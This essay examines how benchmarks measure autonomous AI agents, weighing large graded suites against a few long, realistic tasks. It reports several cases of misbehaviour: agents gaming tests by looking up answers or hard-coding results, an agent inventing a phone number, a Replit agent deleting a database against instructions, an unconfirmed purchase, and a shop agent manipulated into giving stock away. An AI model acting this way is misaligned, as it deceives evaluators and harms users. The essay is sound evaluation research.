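# Few consequential tasks or many small ones: how benchmarks should measure autonomous AI agents

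## Agent benchmarks and what makes a task consequential

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or email. Developers, buyers and governments learn what agents can do mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for judging the results. Most of these tasks are short, and software grades them. Since 2025, a growing number of researchers have instead given an agent one task that takes days or weeks, sometimes with real customers and real money, and then closely reviewed what it did. An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose one design or mix the two, and evaluators disagree about which approach is best.

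AI systems can be agents to a greater or lesser degree. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) reviews existing definitions and finds that people call a system more agentic when its environment is complex, when it needs little supervision and when the model itself determines the next step. The evaluator of an agent has to judge what it changed, such as an edited file, a booked flight or an altered database, rather than mark an answer as on an exam.

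### One task from start to finish

In one task from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests customer-service agents, an online shopper named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. A second language model plays Davis, following instructions that the agent can't see. The simulated customer must make both requests together and, if only one is possible, find out how much each would save before choosing the one that saves more.

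The agent works in an environment with a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. It has a written policy and fifteen tools, seven of which change the database. The policy allows items from a delivered order to be returned or exchanged only once, so the customer cannot do both. In a correct run (one attempt by one agent at one task), the agent looks up the order and tells her that she would get back $54.04 from the return or $41.64 from the exchange. After she chooses the return, the agent asks her to confirm and calls the return tool with the order number, the item number and her credit card. The order's status changes to "return requested", and the simulated customer ends the conversation.

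A program grades the run by multiplying two numbers, each of them 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

The action term is 1 only if the final database is identical to the one the annotators prepared. The output term is 1 only if the agent's messages contain both "54.04" and "41.64". This scoring works only if the instruction allows exactly one correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with an early agent and checked the tasks with low success rates for ambiguity. The benchmark has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and an agent's score is its success rate averaged over tasks. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, scored about 61% on retail and 35% on airline.

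A grade of 1 does not guarantee good work. The agent could have broken the policy by issuing the return without asking Mei Davis to confirm, and the database would look the same. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes this kind of grading as a single yes-or-no check on the end state, which leaves out efficiency and the quality of the conversation.

### From a grade to a claim

A scaffold, or harness, is the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. A score measures the model and the scaffold together. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extended τ-bench to a simulated bank, τ-Banking, with 97 tasks and about 700 policy documents. It gave the same models different ways of searching those documents. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 17.8% of the tasks with keyword search and 24.7% when it could search the files from a command line. Cost varies even more. On a set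 of 164 programming problems, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues found agents of similar accuracy whose costs differed by almost a factor of 100.

A suite is the set of tasks on which an evaluator scores an agent. Its coverage is how much of the work that a claim is about is represented by those tasks. The retail tasks in τ-bench deal with cancellations, returns, exchanges and changes of address. A high score is decent evidence about those and much weaker evidence about customer service in general. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats the items in any benchmark as a sample from a far larger set that the benchmark's builders could have used. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks it reviews, 17.1% used random sampling for at least part of the selection, and 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to get.

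Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. For agents, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, split it into two conditions. Task validity holds if an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity holds if a passing grade means that the agent completed the task. To show how task validity can fail, they used an agent that returned empty responses. It scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, ahead of the agent built on GPT-4o. It could pass tasks in which customers ask for something the airline forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, because the correct outcome is then an unchanged database.

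A score is reliable to the degree that it would recur with other tasks, runs or scaffolds of the same kind. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) follows measurement theory in distinguishing reliability, which is agreement under the same conditions, from validity, which is agreement with what the evaluator means to measure. The empty-response agent would score 38% on every repetition, but that score would not measure its ability to handle airline tickets. Few benchmark builders report even how reliable their scores are. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

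"Reliability" can also describe the agent itself. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use the word for whether an agent behaves consistently, tolerates small disturbances, signals when it is likely to fail and does limited damage when it does. An agent that succeeds at random on half its attempts is unreliable in this sense, but its average score over several hundred tasks can be very stable.

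### Three senses of consequence

A task's consequence is how much depends on its outcome. The term covers three different things, and much of the argument about "consequential" benchmarks is hard to follow unless each has its own name.

A task has live effects if something outside the test changes while the agent works. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had the model Claude run a small office shop with real customers, stock and money. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) records that people manipulated the agent into giving stock away, which left the shop short of that stock. The task involving Mei Davis's water bottle has no live effects, because nobody loses anything if the agent mishandles it.

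A task has outside stakes if the same work would matter a good deal when done for real. In one of the tasks of Shi and colleagues, the agent pays off a $75 credit card balance from a customer's checking account. No money moves in the test, but a bank that gave an agent this job would be trusting it with every customer's account. Rabanser and colleagues cite two real failures by agents. A coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database against instructions, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. TheAgentCompany, a 2024 benchmark of workplace tasks, has "consequential" in its title, and the word can only refer to outside stakes because the company is simulated.

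A result has decision weight if it would change what someone does, which depends on who reads it as well as on the task. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues distinguish model evaluation, which helps researchers learn what improves a model, from downstream evaluation, which helps a company choose an agent to buy. The same suite can serve both, and a small difference in score that is only of interest to researchers might determine which agent the company buys. Public policy has similar cases. Policy analysts cite METR's time horizon, an estimate of how long a task agents can complete, and the researchers who had an agent publish an iOS app warned Apple four weeks before they released their findings.

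An average success rate leaves out all three. It counts a badly formatted reply and a deleted folder as one failure each. Rabanser and colleagues propose a separate safety score that takes severity into account:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity, given a violation)

A language model checks each run for broken rules, and each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits mild violations (0.25) in 8% of tasks scores 1 − 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.98, the same as an agent that commits grave ones (1) in 2% of tasks. Most users would not consider the two equally safe, so weighting violations by severity is only a partial fix. Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall reliability figure because, they argue, an average hides rare catastrophes.

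### Difficulty, length and realism are different things

A bank transfer is easy and takes a person two minutes, but it is consequential when the money is real. It is also harder to grade than it looks. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, includes failures in which the total balance is correct but the agent has violated a recipient's entitlement or an approval rule.

Anthropic's C compiler experiment is the reverse case. It took two weeks of agent work and cost about $20,000, but it ran in a sandbox where the outcome affected nobody. The compiler does have outside stakes, since its faults can spread to the programs people build with it. Claude Plays Pokémon was long and evidently hard, as the model spent some 80 hours stuck in one part of the video game, but it has no stakes at all.

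A simulated company, such as the one in CEO-Bench, has large stakes only on paper, since the agent can bankrupt it without anyone losing a job. Whether an evaluator can learn from the exercise about work that does matter depends on its realism, meaning how closely the conditions match those of the work it represents. Outside stakes always depend on realism because they assume that the work outside would be the same, an assumption that live effects don't require.

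Realistic benchmark tasks often have no real consequences. The problems in *SWE-bench* (2023) come from real bug reports and requests filed with 12 open-source Python projects, but a patch written for the test fixes nothing for those projects' users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares human participants with simulated users on τ-bench's 165 tasks. Human participants make the conversations more realistic, but the orders are still fictional. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and their example of such a task, turning a question into a correct database query, is short and harmless.

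### Task count against consequence

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues classify evaluations by whether the setting is live, how long and complex the task is, how many tasks there are, whether people may step in to help, and whether the evaluator mainly reads logs or computes a score. They treat no single feature as decisive. They call an evaluation open-world if it tests an agent on one or a few long, realistic tasks and is judged mainly by close reading of what the agent did. Live effects are not required, since the compiler and the Pokémon run both qualify despite being sandboxed.

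The table below compares benchmarks by number of tasks, live effects and outside stakes. It omits decision weight, which varies with the reader. The task count for GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional knowledge work, comes from *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a small model tested on it. The entries in the last column are judgements.

| Evaluation | Tasks | Live effects | Outside stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
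| SWE-bench: resolve issues in 12 code projects | 2,294 | None | Faulty software reaches its users |
| GDPval-AA v2: knowledge work from 44 occupations | 220 | None | Vary with the occupation |
| τ-bench: retail and airline customer service | 165 | None | Wrong refunds and bookings |
| τ-Banking: customer service at a bank | 97 | None | Customers' money and accounts |
| C compiler: write one from scratch | 1 | None | Faults in programs built with it |
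| Claude Plays Pokémon: play through the game | 1 | None | None |
| Project Vend: run an office shop | 1 | Real stock and money | A small shop's takings |
| iOS app test: build and publish an app | 1 | An app on the public App Store | Mass submission of spam apps |

The table lists no live effects for any of the four larger suites, but it lists them for half of the single-task evaluations. Running few tasks and running consequential ones are therefore separate choices, though advocates of one often want both. No evaluation in the table combines 100 or more tasks with live effects, partly because of cost. At the compiler's price per task, running each task once in a suite the size of τ-bench would cost $3.3 million. "Few" is also relative. Yao and colleagues describe τ-bench as trading quantity for quality, and its 165 tasks are few compared with SWE-bench.

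### Three questions to put to a suite

An evaluator needs different evidence to determine how good an agent is on average, which of two agents is better, or whether any agent can do a particular task at all.

A shop considering an agent to handle its returns needs to know the agent's average success rate on many tasks that resemble its own. It probably also needs a measure of consistency. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for this purpose. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. GPT-4o's success rate on retail tasks fell from 61% to about 25% when they required it to succeed in all eight of eight runs.

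A buyer choosing between two agents doesn't need an exact average score, but the difference between the agents has to be larger than the noise, and the test conditions have to match those of the job. In the bank simulation, GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.5 by almost seven percentage points when both had to find the relevant documents by keyword search. When Shi and colleagues gave them the right documents at the start, Claude Opus 4.5 led by seven points. One or two long runs can hardly settle such comparisons. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues favour open-world evaluations but concede that these cannot cleanly rank models, because results can vary more between runs of one agent than between agents.

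One genuine success shows that an agent can do the task, but a failure does not show that none can, since the agent may have got stuck on a login page or run out of budget. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 5% and 50 attempts, that chance is about 92%. A published success can therefore come from an agent that fails nineteen times in twenty, so readers need to know how many attempts there were. For a government that wants early warning of a new capability, a single success may be enough, because something that works today only under favourable conditions may soon work widely.

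People disagree over few or many tasks partly because they have different ones of these questions in mind. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues want to find the upper limit of what agents can do, and to find it early. Yao and colleagues were thinking of companies whose agents would hold millions of conversations. Both groups can be right about their own designs. Disagreements are harder to resolve when someone takes one success as a sign that an agent is dependable, or a low average as proof that no agent can do a task.

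## The case for many tasks

Builders of large task suites want to estimate an agent's average success rate and compare agents fairly. With hundreds of tasks, one unusual result barely changes the average. Every agent attempts the same tasks, so a difference in scores is easier to attribute to the agents. The tasks can cover many kinds of work, and anyone with the software can rerun them when a new model comes out.

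Testing many tasks matters because agents perform much better in some fields than in others. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 across fields of professional work. Both models averaged roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but less than 25% in education. An evaluator who ran a single task would have tested only one field, without knowing how typical it was. Researchers can also check a large collection of tasks for gaps in coverage. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) did this by mapping 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks to 1,016 US occupations.

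### Shared challenges and progress

The Stanford statistician David Donoho argued in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017) that scored competitions did more for machine learning than any single technique. He calls them the common task framework, a name he takes from the linguist Mark Liberman. Competitors get the same public training data and the same task of deriving a prediction rule from it. A referee then runs each rule on test data the competitors have never seen and automatically reports a score. In the Netflix challenge, for example, teams competed for $1 million to predict how users would rate films.

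The framework grew out of the failure of early machine translation research. In the 1960s J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed the American work and judged the field prone to "glamor and deceit", because researchers admired theories of language that produced poor translations. His verdict stopped almost all US work in the field for decades. The field recovered after a team at IBM began training translation systems on Canadian parliamentary records in English and French. By the late 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA had adopted scored competitions in which the standards body NIST held the hidden test data.

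Liberman summarizes the experience by saying that error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year towards a floor, mostly through small improvements. A gain of 1% can be worth celebrating. This favours large suites, because the smallest possible change in score on a suite of ten pass-or-fail tasks is ten percentage points.

Donoho goes further and claims that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that used the framework systematically. That is a correlation, and some of the causation may run the other way, because sponsors could only hold competitions on problems that were ready to be scored. Donoho (2023) later qualified the claim in *Data Science at the Singularity*, arguing that competitions bring rapid progress only where researchers also share their data and code. If contestants keep their methods secret, the field learns who won but not why, and random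 tweaks can win a close contest by luck. Most of the leading agents are built by companies that keep their training methods private, so researchers can compare scores on agent leaderboards but learn little about the methods behind them.

### Who picks the task

An experimenter who reports on a single task chooses which task to run, how many times to run it and which run to write up, and readers usually can't see those choices. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of all tasks of some kind. An experimenter who tries it on ten of them has a 99.8% chance of getting at least one success and at least one failure, and could then report only one or the other without saying anything false.

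A fixed suite takes away most of this freedom to choose tasks. The suite's builder usually chose the tasks before the agent existed, and the average includes failures as well as successes, so neither enthusiasts nor sceptics can pick a task that suits their view of the agent. A referee with hidden test data is a remedy for selected demonstrations and also for Pierce's complaint, which was about theories.

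Someone still has to choose the tasks. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) criticises earlier benchmarks whose builders drew tasks from their own team's computer activity, which favoured the work of computer-science academics. Other builders follow stated rules. GDPval selects tasks for their economic value. *JobBench* (2026) has 130 tasks from 35 occupations, chosen largely because workers in a survey of more than 1,500 people said they would like to hand such work to an AI. Either rule can bias an average, but readers can see and dispute a stated rule, which they can't do with an experimenter's private choice.

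The people who run the suite also have some choices, above all which scaffold to use. When Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, it passed 7.2% of tasks in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, and 20.5% in OpenClaw, an open scaffold. A company could report whichever score it preferred, and it can also choose which suites to mention.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, ICLR 2026) attempts to standardise these conditions. It tested 9 models on 9 existing benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. The total was twice the cost of Anthropic's single C compiler. Before HAL, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of the models on the same scaffold, so most published comparisons mixed differences between models with differences between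 scaffolds.

The standardised runs showed patterns that a one-off test could not. In 21 of 36 comparisons, setting a model to reason for longer did not improve its accuracy. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 and another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Claude models did better with one of the two browser scaffolds and OpenAI's models did better with the other, so a test on either scaffold alone would have favoured one company's models.

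The researchers also had a language model search the logs for behaviour they specified, then checked a sample of the flagged cases by hand. Some agents had cheated. In eight cases on AssistantBench, which asks agents to find information on the web, they found the benchmark's answers on the dataset site Hugging Face or in a paper. On two science benchmarks, agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Other agents did things that would have been harmful outside a test, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card.

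Some of the faults were in the tests. On three benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in about 40% of failed tasks, though the obstacle did not necessarily cause the failure. Kapoor and colleagues also found from the logs that an agent supplied with τ-bench had real test tasks among its worked examples, so they had to discard its runs, which they had already paid for.

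These findings weaken any score reported without its logs, but they don't favour small suites. The search on three of the benchmarks covered 1,634 transcripts, and a researcher who read only ten or twenty would probably have missed all eight looked-up answers. A bigger problem for builders of large suites is the claim that anyone can rerun them. Some providers change a model without changing its name, so a repeat may not test the same system. Cost is also a limit. The team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because it expected those runs to cost about $20,000.

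### Agents' Last Exam

HAL reused existing benchmarks, many of whose tasks would take a person minutes or hours. Agents' Last Exam (ALE), led from the University of California, Berkeley, is an attempt to build a large suite of long, valuable tasks. More than 250 experts contributed projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. The suite has 1,490 tasks in 55 subfields. Sun and colleagues formed the subfields by grouping the occupations in US federal classifications, leaving out physical work. By their count, 16 earlier benchmarks together miss 13 of the 55.

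Each task runs on a virtual machine. The agent gets a description, input files and the professional software for the job, and it can save its work in only one folder. A reference solution stays hidden until the agent has finished, and then a program compares the agent's work with it. The program usually checks a yes-or-no condition first, for example that the path of a cutting tool hits nothing it shouldn't. If the work meets that condition, the program measures its quality, such as the accuracy of the finished surface. If not, the work scores zero.

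This method limits which tasks the suite can contain. Sun and colleagues say they would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because nobody could check the result objectively. They would accept a request to reproduce a particular existing game, since a program can feed both versions the same inputs and compare what happens.

They regard contamination, where a model has been trained on the test material or developers have optimised for specific tasks, as a central threat, so they released only 150 tasks. Another 1,017 are private, and 323 were still awaiting quality control. They plan to move private tasks into the public set over time to replace old ones, about every six months according to Snorkel AI's leaderboard page, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*.

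In the first results, from June 2026, GPT-5.5 in Codex led, passing 24.0% of the public tasks. No agent passed more than one of the 38 tasks in the hardest tier. The second result is less striking because Sun and colleagues describe that tier as the workflows on which most agents score 0%. If they sorted tasks partly by agents' results, the sorting itself would produce very low scores there.

### Training to the test

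The main objection to large suites is that developers can train a model on any task precise enough to grade automatically. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An automatic grader can serve as that program, so anyone who builds a gradeable task has also built most of a training exercise, and developers can write thousands more like it.

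A suite is saturated when the best agents score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the centre that co-leads ALE, reported in July that many agent benchmarks were saturating rapidly. The table compares ALE with successive versions of Terminal-Bench, a suite of command-line tasks. The June figures come from Sun and colleagues, and the July figure comes from the newsletter. The autumn figures come from the pages of Snorkel AI, a company that helps to fund ALE, including the company's *Agents' Last Exam* page for the first version.

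| Suite | Date | Leading model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE v1, all public tasks | June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 24.0% |
| ALE v1, all public tasks | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.6% |
| ALE v1, all public tasks | Autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% |
| ALE v1, hardest tier | June 2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.6% |
| ALE v1, hardest tier | Autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.8% |
| ALE v1.1 | Autumn 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 47.5% |
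| Terminal-Bench 2 | June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 82% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 42.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8% |

ALE is not saturated, but the best result on its hardest tier rose from one task solved to six within months. Terminal-Bench 2 had much less room for improvement by June.

It is impossible to tell from rising scores alone whether agents have become more capable or have only had more practice at this kind of test. GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 82% of Terminal-Bench but only 23.3% of the 105 ALE tasks that run on Linux. Sun and colleagues explain the gap by saying that their tasks are harder and longer. Heavy training on tasks resembling Terminal-Bench would also produce a gap, and the two scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Sun and colleagues suspect that training partly explains why agents do better in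 some fields than others, because they are trained far more on work close to programming.

ALE is already a target. OpenAI featured it in the launch of GPT-5.6 in July 2026, about a month after the paper, and a company that advertises a score has a reason to train for it. Sun and colleagues partly want this. Like Donoho, they argue that a field tends to progress faster once it has a widely used test with checkable results. Training an agent on accounting tasks is a sensible way to teach it accounting. But if the score rises faster than the ability, a buyer who sees only the score cannot tell that this has happened.

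### Private tasks and harder successors

Builders of large suites reply that they can keep tasks private, rotate them and replace the suite when it becomes too easy. Hidden test data was part of the common task framework from the start, and it works well against memorised or looked-up answers. For example, the AssistantBench agents found answers on Hugging Face, which keeping the answers private would have prevented.

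Keeping tasks private offers much less protection against training on similar tasks. ALE's 150 public examples show developers the format, the software and the style of grading, which is enough to build imitations. If the suite is a good sample of professional work, training on imitations should also make agents better at that work. If it is a poor sample, scores on both the public and private tasks will rise but will be a poor guide to how well agents do the job.

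Evaluators could at least measure contamination, the simpler problem, by scoring each agent on public and private tasks separately. A growing gap in favour of the public tasks would point to contamination. The published ALE scores don't allow that comparison. Snorkel AI states that private tasks determine the official leaderboard, but the results on its page for v1.1 are for 122 public tasks, so for now the private pool does little to protect those scores.

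Rotation also makes scores harder to compare over time. GPT-6 Astra in Codex passed 34.2% of tasks in the first version of ALE and 42.6% in v1.1, so a reader who compares headline figures across versions will mistake part of the effect of changing the suite for progress. Running the same agents on both versions solves this, and falling prices make that easier. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Luna at 25.0% on the first version for an estimated $21, a higher pass rate than any agent had in June. Outsiders also can't rerun private tasks or check them for faults.

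A harder successor makes it possible to rank agents again, but it requires a steady supply of new expert work. ALE's organisers plan to have 5,000 tasks by the end of 2026. Developers can train for a successor in the same way, because it too needs an automatic grader. Results on new private tasks can support a ranking of agents on work that a program can check. They are much weaker evidence about work like designing a new game, which ALE leaves out because no program could check it.

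## The case for a few consequential tasks

One of the main objections that Kapoor and colleagues raise to benchmarks in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* is that the tasks are restricted to work that a program can check. Builders of large suites choose tasks that they can specify exactly, grade automatically and run cheaply. A score on such tasks can overestimate or underestimate what an agent can do elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to keep benchmarks but add a few long, realistic tasks, giving each a large budget and reading the agent's logs closely.

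### Scores that are too high or too low

Developers can train a model for any task precise enough to grade, so benchmark scores can be too high. Kapoor and colleagues give an example in which such training makes a model less useful. A model that always guesses scores higher on multiple-choice medical questions than one that sometimes declines to answer, but a doctor who relied on its guesses could harm a patient. Benchmarks also leave out much of the mess of real work, such as vague requests and unexpected events. SWE-bench's automated tests pass many patches that the software's maintainers would reject.

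Scores can be too low when an agent that could do the task fails for an unrelated reason, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors), a limit on requests or a badly built menu. They can also be too low because an evaluator with hundreds of tasks can't spend thousands of dollars on each, so the suite misses anything an agent can do only with a lot of time and computing.

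Benchmark errors can push scores up or down, so readers cannot correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount. A score of 40% could belong to an agent that has practised for the test or to a better one that kept running into CAPTCHAs. Repairs are slow, because many faults come to light only when a more capable model finds a shortcut, and the builder then has to release a new version. An evaluator with one task can do a trial run, fix what goes wrong and step in by hand during the real test.

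These are good reasons to distrust a bare score, but some apply more to careless benchmarking than to large suites. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, for example, found incidental obstacles by searching the logs of large suites. The stronger argument for small samples is about what the evaluator wants to know.

### The best an agent can do

Upper-bound elicitation means finding the best an agent can do with an ample budget and incidental obstacles removed. Kapoor and colleagues point out that evaluators need a large sample only to estimate an average. One success is enough to show that an agent can do a task, so an evaluator with that aim can spend the whole budget on a single task. The $20,000 that Anthropic spent on its C compiler would have paid for about 20 attempts at publishing an iOS app, or more than 10,000 runs at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average price per run.

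With a single task, a person can also stand by to solve a CAPTCHA or restart a crashed program. Human help sometimes determines whether the agent succeeds. In March 2026 Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Without human help, both agents gamed the measure of success. With a person guiding it, Claude Code succeeded, and its network could carry out multi-step computations it had not seen in training. The guided run is better evidence of what is possible, but it is hard to say how much of the success was due to the person.

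This argument shows that a few tasks are enough to establish an upper bound, but not that a few runs are. An agent that succeeds in one attempt out of twenty will usually fail in a single run. Fifty attempts would very probably include a success, but they would cost $50,000 at the price of the iOS test and $1 million at the price of the compiler. Long runs partly make up for this, because an agent with a large budget can fail and try again within one run.

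### Five dimensions of an open-world evaluation

Kapoor and colleagues place evaluations on a scale, in this order: single questions, open-ended chat, agent benchmarks that check only the outcome, agent benchmarks with log analysis, and open-world evaluations. The table compares a typical benchmark with an open-world evaluation on the five dimensions they use.

| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
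|---|---|---|
| Openness | A sandbox, closed off from the outside world | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work, in many steps that depend on each other |
| Number of tasks | A large suite | One task or a small set |
| Human intervention | People only set up the environment | People may help with obstacles unrelated to the ability under test |
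| Method of evaluation | One overall score across many runs | Close analysis of the agent's logs |

The same tasks can be closer to an open-world evaluation or to an ordinary agent benchmark, depending on how they are graded. GDPval's designers intended experts to grade the work by hand, which makes it resemble an open-world evaluation. But evaluators usually report results from GDPval-AA, where a language model does the grading, which makes that version much closer to an ordinary benchmark. Documentation matters too. Anthropic used agents to find security flaws in the Firefox browser, mainly in order to fix them. Kapoor and colleagues would count such a project as an evaluation only if someone had systematically and publicly documented what the agent did.

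Openness covers live effects, but none of the five dimensions requires outside stakes or a decision that depends on the result, so a video game can qualify. The reason to choose consequential tasks comes from another part of the argument, that these tests can warn people early about new abilities. A warning is useful only if someone would act on it, so evaluators who want to give one have to choose tasks that matter to somebody.

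### Publishing an iOS app

Kapoor and colleagues set up a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run open-world evaluations. Its 17 members come from universities, government, civil society and industry, and they planned a new experiment every month or two. Princeton University reports that they have completed several. In the first, they asked an agent to build a simple iOS app and publish it on Apple's App Store.

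The team was more interested in the paperwork than in the code. To publish an app, a developer has to obtain signing certificates, prepare screenshots and a description, put a privacy policy on a public web page and answer compliance questionnaires. Apple's reviewers may then reject the app and ask for changes. The agent had a virtual Mac with administrator rights and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. It was responsible for every step except those that Apple reserves for people, such as setting up the developer account and releasing the approved app. The team judged success mainly by whether the app appeared on the store, but also counted how often people had to step in.

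The team ran Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw scaffold. They told the agent that it was being evaluated, that they would count avoidable requests for help against it, and that it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. A model that knows it is being observed may behave better than usual, which would make a test of its honesty unreliable. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this matters much less for a test of ability, because an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew about the test.

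Two dry runs exposed faults in the scaffold. Both stopped before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. Preparing the machine, the logging and the accounts took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model costs.

In the full run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write an app for breathing exercises, publish a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. During the wait, the scaffold woke the agent every five minutes to check for news, instead of OpenClaw's default of every thirty minutes. Building and submitting the app cost about $25, and the checks cost about $975. Partway through, without being told to save money, the agent began to delegate the checks to subagents and keep shorter notes. Its running cost fell from $35 an hour, which would have come to $8,400 over ten days, to $3 an hour.

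People stepped in five times. Apple blocks automated clicks on sensitive dialogs such as two-factor authentication, so a person had to handle those and log in to the developer account. Someone restarted OpenClaw after a crash, and the team approved the release, as Apple's policy requires. Kapoor and colleagues attribute these four interventions to Apple's rules or to the infrastructure. They acknowledge that classing the crash as an infrastructure fault was a judgement call, and a company that wanted an agent to work unattended would probably count it as a failure. The fifth intervention was avoidable, because the agent asked for help when it could not find login details that the team had already given it for monitoring the review. It then found a stored access key and carried on.

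The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's review form, entering one reserved for fictional use instead of asking the team. Nobody noticed until a later review of the logs. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their instructions contributed, since they had told the agent that unnecessary requests for help would count against it. If so, knowing about the test did change how the agent behaved, although the app it published was still real.

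Apple's approval worked as a lenient pass-or-fail grade. The reviewers accepted the false phone number, a sound switch that did nothing and a store screenshot with visible formatting errors. An evaluator who checked only whether the app was on the store would have missed all three faults, just as one who reads only a benchmark's final score would miss similar faults. The reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment did not show whether the agent could deal with a rejection.

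Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple's product security team in advance because they were concerned that spammers could soon use agents to submit thousands of apps. A spammer would pay for the setup only once and could reuse it for every submission.

### The C compiler

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed ten earlier open-world evaluations, run between February 2025 and March 2026. Almost all lacked at least one of four things: a clear statement of what the test measured, a record of human help, public logs, or the cost reported alongside the result. They think people reacted so differently to two of the best-known projects because there was no clear statement of what was being tested.

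Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler from scratch for the C language. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. Their compiler can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of a demanding set of tests written for GCC, the standard open-source compiler. However, its output runs less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. The compiler also relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs.

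Enthusiasts were impressed that agents had done months of expert work in days. Critics found the compiler poor compared with what a competent engineer would produce. One user complained on the project's public page that it could not compile "hello world", the first program most people learn to write. Kapoor and colleagues think both groups were partly right. The project was strong evidence that agents can work productively for weeks on a well-specified task, but weak evidence that they can produce software fit for use.

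In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who built Clang, one of GCC's main rivals, regards the compiler project as a milestone because the agents kept a whole engineering system coherent. He compares the result to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. But he also found design choices that seem intended to pass tests, and he doubts that the compiler will work well beyond those tests.

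The diagnosis by Kapoor and colleagues is somewhat unfair to Carlini. He called the project a "capability benchmark" and said he wanted to find what models can only just do. He had also specified the product, including that it should be compatible with GCC and compile Linux. He did not say in advance how good the code had to be, and doing so might have helped. But he listed the compiler's defects in his own report, so the disagreement was partly about which ability deserved attention.

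Lattner's criticism is more serious for the wider argument. The compiler was one long task, but the agents worked towards passing automated tests, and they appear to have fitted their code to those tests. Giving an agent one huge task does not remove the overfitting that Kapoor and colleagues criticize in benchmarks, or the problem of training data. The agents had no internet access, but Lattner says the model's training data clearly included the code of GCC and of LLVM, the project that includes Clang.

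It is also hard to separate the agents' work from Carlini's. When the agents started compiling the Linux kernel, all 16 got stuck on the same bug and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini then wrote a new test program that compiled most of the kernel with GCC and only the remaining files with the new compiler, so that each agent could work on a different bug. The survey understates the human role in this project by listing it as monitoring.

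### Cursor's browser

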